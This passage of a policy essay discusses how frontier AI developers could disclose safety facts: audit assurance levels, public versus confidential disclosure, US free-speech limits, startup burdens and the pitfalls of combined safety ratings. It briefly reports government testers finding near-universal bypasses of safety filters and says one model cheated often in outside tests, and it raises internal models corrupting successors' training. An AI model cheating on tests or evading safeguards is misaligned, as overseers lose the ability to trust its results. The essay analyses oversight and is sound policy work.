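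That objection is convincing for judgements about loss of control but much weaker for simple measurements. Gujarat's auditors measured specific pollutants against legal limits, so a second agency could repeat their readings. A second tester could likewise repeat a count of the drug doses a model made up. More of the evidence should be public when the method is less settled.

### Four levels of assurance

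Auditors can report how much they relied on what the company told them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for doing this.

- **Level 1** matches the best practice at the time of the proposal, in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
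- **Level 2** requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Level 3** takes even less on trust and is not yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

METR's work at Anthropic had some features of level 2, including interviews and extensive internal data, but it covered only one subject. An assurance level describes how confident the auditor can be, and the auditor may be far more confident than someone who reads only the redacted report. A standard label should therefore show the level of assurance and, separately, whether the company removed anything important from the report.

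Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to expire when the company changes the model or its safeguards. They would let auditors choose their own measures, ban companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they might benefit from a larger market for audits, though some of these rules would also restrict their employers.

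Expert time may be harder to find than money. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. A regulator that wanted similar reviews of five subjects at ten companies twice a year would need about 60 full-time people. It would make more sense to save this kind of review for the hardest questions and check simple facts with random repeat tests.

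### What should stay private

Publishing everything would avoid some of these problems but create others. Anthropic's reasons for withholding information are that it might help malicious people or be commercially sensitive, as details of computing and training are. Publishing secret test questions would also let developers train on them.

In most cases a developer can publish the result and keep back only the part that does damage.

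| Subject | For the public | For regulators and trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Score, test conditions and margin of error | The model's answers, which could help an attacker |
| Safeguards | Share of attacks that succeeded, with the date | Attack methods that still work |
| Private tests | What the test covers, with sample questions | The remaining questions and answers |
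| Training compute | A range | The best estimate and how the developer made it |

Private sharing can improve safety directly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around them, including some that worked on almost any request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. If the testers had published those methods immediately, criminals could have used them before the companies strengthened the filters.

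Most secrets can also be temporary. A tester could publish an attack after the developer has blocked it, as security researchers usually do with software flaws. This works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't update copies that people already have.

Redactions of commercial secrets are harder to judge. Publishing information that helps competitors build more capable models faster may increase the risk for everyone, but a company would also want to hide that information for profit. Readers can't tell which reason mattered more to Anthropic. An outside body that saw the full report could decide whether each redaction was necessary, which would be better than leaving the decision to the company that benefits.

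### Facts about models used inside the company

A developer's own use of AI shows how such a division might work. Regulators care about this use because a model that writes code for its successor could introduce security flaws or corrupt the training data. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks, but it doesn't specify which facts the summaries should contain.

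Charnock and colleagues propose questions about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. Definitions that cover only unreleased models would miss a public model that the company also uses to generate training data.

Their proposal divides the answers roughly like this:

| Question | Public answer | Confidential answer |
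|---|---|---|
| How is the model related to those on sale? | The model family, after a short delay | The same information straight away |
| How much of the company's AI use does it account for? | A rounded or relative figure | Computing hours |
| What does it do? | General tasks, such as coding or creating training data | The exact systems it works on, and how long it works without a person steering it |
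| What limits it? | A summary of the safeguards | Details that could help someone evade them |

Developers would also report scores on a few tests of AI research skills after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. This would give regulators regular results, including for models that developers never release.

But the proposal leaves too much choice about units, because it lets developers measure an internal model's share of the company's AI use by operations, computing hours or tokens. Suppose the model produces 30% of all tokens but needs 3.5 times as many operations per token as the company's other models. Its share is then 30% by tokens and 60% by operations. Two companies with identical use could report different figures, so a standard would have to choose one unit.

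Companies can also use general descriptions to hide bad news. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not want to admit how little its staff supervise its agents. A company could publish the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviewed, which would reveal little about its methods. "Reviewed" would need a definition so that companies couldn't count a two-second glance as a review.

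Staff surveys are a poor substitute for such counts. Anthropic reported that its employees felt four times as productive on average with an early Mythos model. But METR reviewed the February report and found that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the company asked its questions.

### What US law lets a government demand

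In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Since a 1985 Supreme Court ruling, governments have been able to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service fairly easily, as long as the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not too burdensome. A law that makes a company express an opinion usually faces a much harder test, called strict scrutiny, which most laws fail.

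Two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, show where the difficulty begins.

A California law required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court kept this requirement blocked because it made companies give opinions about which speech was harmful. Sending the reports confidentially to a regulator did not solve this problem. But the court indicated that a duty to measure and report some other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

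In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the social network X challenged a law that required companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court decided that this law, too, probably compelled opinions on controversial subjects. A company had to explain its existing rules in the state's categories, so it could not simply copy them.

These rulings suggest that it is legally safer for a state to require a measured quantity than a developer's assessment of its own risk. Asking whether a model's biological risk is "low", "moderate" or "high" is asking for an opinion. The state could instead specify 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons, require the developer to report how many the model refused, and publish its own judgement of the risk.

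A number can still be controversial. If the 1,000 requests asked for "hateful" jokes, the state would have to decide what is hateful, and the case would look more like the one about X. The number of training operations and errors in drug doses are much less politically contentious.

Later cases give this distinction some support but don't settle it. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law that requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but declined to block another that requires them to report their greenhouse gas emissions. This split resembles the difference between an assessed risk and a measured quantity, but the court didn't explain its decision. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, which is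 mildly encouraging for factual disclosure about AI. Courts elsewhere may view the laws in New York and Illinois differently.

### The burden on small developers

Perault objects that disclosure rules burden startups the most. This is a reasonable objection to a rule that applies to companies of every size. If a report costs $1 million to prepare, it takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but half the revenue of a startup with $2 million.

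A compute threshold exempts nearly all startups. At the chip speed and efficiency used earlier, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each costs around $140 million, and a developer with that much to spend can also afford a $1 million report.

The EU's threshold for models with systemic risk is a tenth as high, which implies a training cost of about $14 million at the same price. A $1 million report would add 7% to that cost, which a young company would notice. Each new model would also need a new report.

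Exempting small firms creates a problem for the hospital, because the supplier of its letter-writing tool may be a small firm that adapted somebody else's model, and the supplier's instructions and filters affect how often the tool makes mistakes. It makes sense to exempt the supplier from a long report on catastrophic risk, since it could add little to what the developer already reports. But the supplier could still run the same test of dose errors as other suppliers, especially if hospitals or a public body paid to build the test and check the answers, so that each supplier paid only for its own run.

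## Should the facts be combined into one rating?

A hospital buyer with an afternoon to compare ten models won't have time to read the test conditions, error rates and audit reports for each one. One grade per model would take a minute to read. People could also use the grade in contracts, insurance policies and headlines, where it might put more pressure on developers than a table that few people understand. But somebody has to decide how much each fact counts towards the grade, and that choice can determine which model looks riskier.

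### Choosing the weights

Suppose a rater scores two models from 0 to 10 on three facts, with higher scores being worse, and takes a weighted average.

| | Dangerous capability | Safeguard failure | Incidents | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

With equal weights, model B looks riskier than model A. If the rater gives dangerous capability a weight of 0.6, A looks riskier, although neither model has changed. When the other two facts share the remaining weight equally, A looks riskier if dangerous capability has a weight above 0.4.

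The right weight for each fact in a combined rating depends partly on which harms the reader most wants to avoid, so no experiment can show whether it should be 35% or 45%. A regulator worried about stolen models might give capability nearly all the weight, since a thief can remove the safeguards. A hospital might care only about incidents.

The order can also flip when the weights stay the same. A rater might rescale each fact so that the safest model tested gets 0 and the riskiest gets 10. If A and B are the only models, A then scores 10, 0 and 0 and B scores 0, 10 and 10, so B looks worse, with an average of 6.7 against A's 3.3. Adding a third model with original scores of 6, 10 and 10 stretches the scales for safeguards and incidents, and B's scores on them drop to 3.8 and 1.4. B's average falls to 1.7 while A's stays at 3.3, so A now looks worse. Decision analysts call this rank reversal,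 and it is a good reason to use fixed scales.

More seriously, averages let a good score cancel a bad one. A model that knows nothing about weapons but never refuses a request would get the same average for capability and safeguards as one that knows everything and always refuses. But a model with no dangerous knowledge can't help anyone build a weapon, however weak its safeguards are. Multiplying the two scores would reflect this, but a score from 0 to 10 has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether an 8 is twice as dangerous as a 4.

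### A model of expected harm

The main alternative to weighting is to estimate harm in units that can be multiplied. Anterola and colleagues do this for each way that criminals could use a model:

added harm = *s* × (harm with AI − harm without AI),

where harm is the number of attempts per year × the chance of success × the harm per success. The multiplier *s* depends on how the developer releases the model, and equals 1 if the public can use it through the developer's servers.

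One of their ten cyber pathways is ransomware against large companies, in which attackers lock a company's systems and demand payment.

1. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed, at a cost of $4 million each, so the expected harm is $100 billion.
2. A model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, brings 10% more attempts. These 5,000 attempts succeed 60% of the time and add $12 billion.
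3. The total with AI is $112 billion. Subtracting the $100 billion leaves $12 billion of added harm.
4. The multiplier then adjusts this for the type of release.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $24 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | 1 | $12 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
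| Vetted customers | 0.009 | $108 million |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | About 0 |

This improves on weights because each number describes something people could measure, such as the share of criminals who get past the vetting. But Anterola and colleagues stress that the values are illustrative. They didn't base the multipliers on measurements, and they chose the starting values for the ten pathways so that the total would match an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion).

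Even the best-supported figure is uncertain. The 60% comes from the 32-step simulated attack, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, a 95% interval for the success rate is about 26% to 88%, which would put the added harm between $5 billion and $18 billion. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack instead gives 8.4%, or about $1.7 billion in added harm. Step 2 assumes that AI helps only the new attackers. If it raised everyone's success rate to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion.

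The total for all ten pathways is $67.9 billion a year with public access. About 73% of this comes from less sophisticated crimes, such as phishing and email fraud. The calculation leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI, and the total would fall to $30.7 billion if better defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the less sophisticated crimes.

The total is also a poor way to distinguish models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in only 2 of 10 runs, but its total is $55.9 billion. A model that never completed it would still have a total of $49.9 billion, because the figures for common crimes stay the same. In this version of the calculation, the type of release affects the total far more than the difference in test results does.

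The calculation is more useful for showing what safeguards would have to achieve. To bring the total below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level with public access. Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion threshold from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, but they apply it to a year of mostly small crimes rather than to a single incident, as the law does.

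They don't give a figure for biological weapons because there is too little evidence. Researchers can compare estimates of cybercrime with breach reports and ransom payments, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost no comparable data. An attacker would also have to succeed at several stages, from planning to delivery, and most tests cover the early ones. If a model raised the chance of successful planning from 80% to 100%, the chance of a successful attack would rise by only a quarter. The biggest unknown is how much AI helps with the physical work.

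A regulator that rated models by expected harm would have a rough figure for cyberattacks but none for biological risk. Adding up only the available figures would treat the biological risk as zero.

### Company thresholds

Developers set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a rater can't avoid this arithmetic by counting how many thresholds each model has crossed. The table extends Anterola and colleagues' comparison to newer versions of two policies, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and also includes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

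| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: removes obstacles to attacking at scale. Critical: can attack many well-defended systems without human help |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Enough help to groups with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: meaningful help to novices |
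| Faster AI research | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Progress speeds up "substantially" | Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A rating based on crossed thresholds would have made Mythos Preview look safer than GPT-5.5, even though Mythos Preview completed three times as many runs of the simulated attack. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability in April 2026 and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models anyway, so the missing threshold doesn't show that the company was careless.

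The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline in its threshold for new types of biological or chemical weapons. Google also considers whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, so a competitor's careless release could make a Google model easier to approve.

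Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research are more similar than they look. A year at double the normal speed produces one extra year of progress, and so do three months at five times the normal speed. But a steady speed-up of between two and five times could cross Anthropic's threshold without crossing OpenAI's. Anterola and colleagues calculated that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast as its earlier trend, which is within that range.

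Thresholds also change quickly. Anthropic revised its threshold for new types of weapon in May, two months before Anterola and colleagues published their comparison, which used the old wording. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

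### Ratings of AI companies

Some organisations already publish ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collects public documents, test results and answers to a survey, and seven outside experts grade each company from A to F in each area. The experts choose their own weights, and the institute averages their grades.

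| | Overall | Score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but below both on current harms, so a buyer who cared mainly about current harms would rank Meta last of the three. Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary, and the institute added two indicators between editions.

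The indicators include safety benchmark results, but also whether a company protects whistleblowers, sells to the military, or endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all seven experts thought a company was mediocre or that they disagreed completely.

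Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 weighted criteria mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers published the reasoning and supporting quotes behind all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can see why they gave it.

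The two ratings agree that Anthropic comes first and that even the leaders have serious gaps. But this is weak confirmation, because the institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same headings as the four parts of Stelling and colleagues' assessment. The grades also sound very different, since the institute gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, which would be a fail in most schools. Some of this gap may reflect changes to the framework, because the institute collected its evidence about six months after the other assessment came out.

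Companies can rank quite differently depending on what a rating measures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta take the top four places in the safety index but landed in the middle of the 2025 transparency index, which IBM led. The institute did not rate IBM.

Neither safety rating shows which model a hospital should buy. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index does not certify how safely individual models perform. Every Anthropic model gets the same C+, although Claude Opus 5 cheated far more often than Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's tests. Stelling and colleagues rated companies' documents, and a company may not do what it promises in them. A company grade could still help a buyer who expects to rely on one developer for years, because the developer's models will change much sooner than its practices.

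### Why ESG ratings disagree

Investors have had the same problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance issues. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six major rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One agency could rate a company as a leader while another rated it as mediocre.

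Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon traced the disagreement to three sources.

| Source | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Two agencies include the same subjects but value them differently | 6% |

Differences in weights explained very little of the disagreement between ESG ratings. If the same is true of AI ratings, a regulator would achieve more by standardising how developers measure each fact than by getting everyone to agree on how important it is. Measurement is certainly a problem for AI, since testers don't share a definition of cheating. But ESG ratings combine dozens of subjects, so changing one weight usually has little effect. A rating based on only three facts could depend much more on its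 weights, as the example of models A and B shows.

The study also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company tended to score it well on unrelated subjects. The experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index could easily do the same, because each may have a view of the company before grading its whistleblowing policy.

Bond ratings from different agencies agree much more closely than ESG ratings do. Bond raters all try to predict whether a borrower will repay, and investors eventually find out who was right. AI raters have no equivalent outcome to predict for "safety". Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, so an official grade would turn one disputed set of choices into a standard.

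### Separate facts with reference values

A middle course is to publish a short panel of separate facts, each next to a reference value, and let others build ratings from them. With invented reference values, the panel for the two models might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B | Typical frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Safeguard failure | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Incidents | 3 | 4 | 3 |

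A buyer can quickly see that A is unusually capable but well protected, while B is less capable and easier to misuse. The averages of 4.3 and 4.7 don't show this. The reference values also partly replace an interpretive label, because they show whether a number is high without anyone having to decide what is acceptable.

If models are compared with the current average, they could all become more dangerous without any of them looking worse. A fixed reference, such as the average in a certain year or the error rate of human doctors, would show that trend, but a fixed model average would gradually become less useful for choosing among the models on the market. Showing comparisons with both the current average and a fixed reference would add only one column.

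Sometimes two models can be compared without choosing weights. If one model is worse on every fact, it is worse in any weighted average. This happens more often when the panel has fewer facts. If the facts were unrelated, one of the two models would be worse on every fact a quarter of the time with a panel of three, but only about 3% of the time with a panel of six. Real facts are often related, which would make clear results more common.

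When the result is mixed, the hospital can first reject every product above its limit for invented drug doses and then choose the cheapest of the rest. That way, a good score on something else can't make up for dangerous letters.

Readers still need to consider the facts on a panel together. Weak safeguards matter much more in a model with dangerous knowledge, so the panel should show capability and safeguard failure next to each other, along with who can use the model. A regulator could also use these facts to estimate expected harm, starting with rough assumptions and replacing them as better measurements become available.

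Many buyers will still want a single grade, and newspapers and consultants will produce one whether or not a regulator does. A public panel of facts would at least let anyone recalculate these ratings, provided the raters publish their weights. A good rater would also publish the range of weights for which its ranking holds. For models A and B, it would tell readers that A is riskier only if dangerous capability counts for more than 40% of the total weight.

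Raters also need a rule for missing facts, so that a developer can't improve its grade by leaving out its worst result. They could give missing facts the lowest score, as Medicare does when nursing homes don't report their staffing data.
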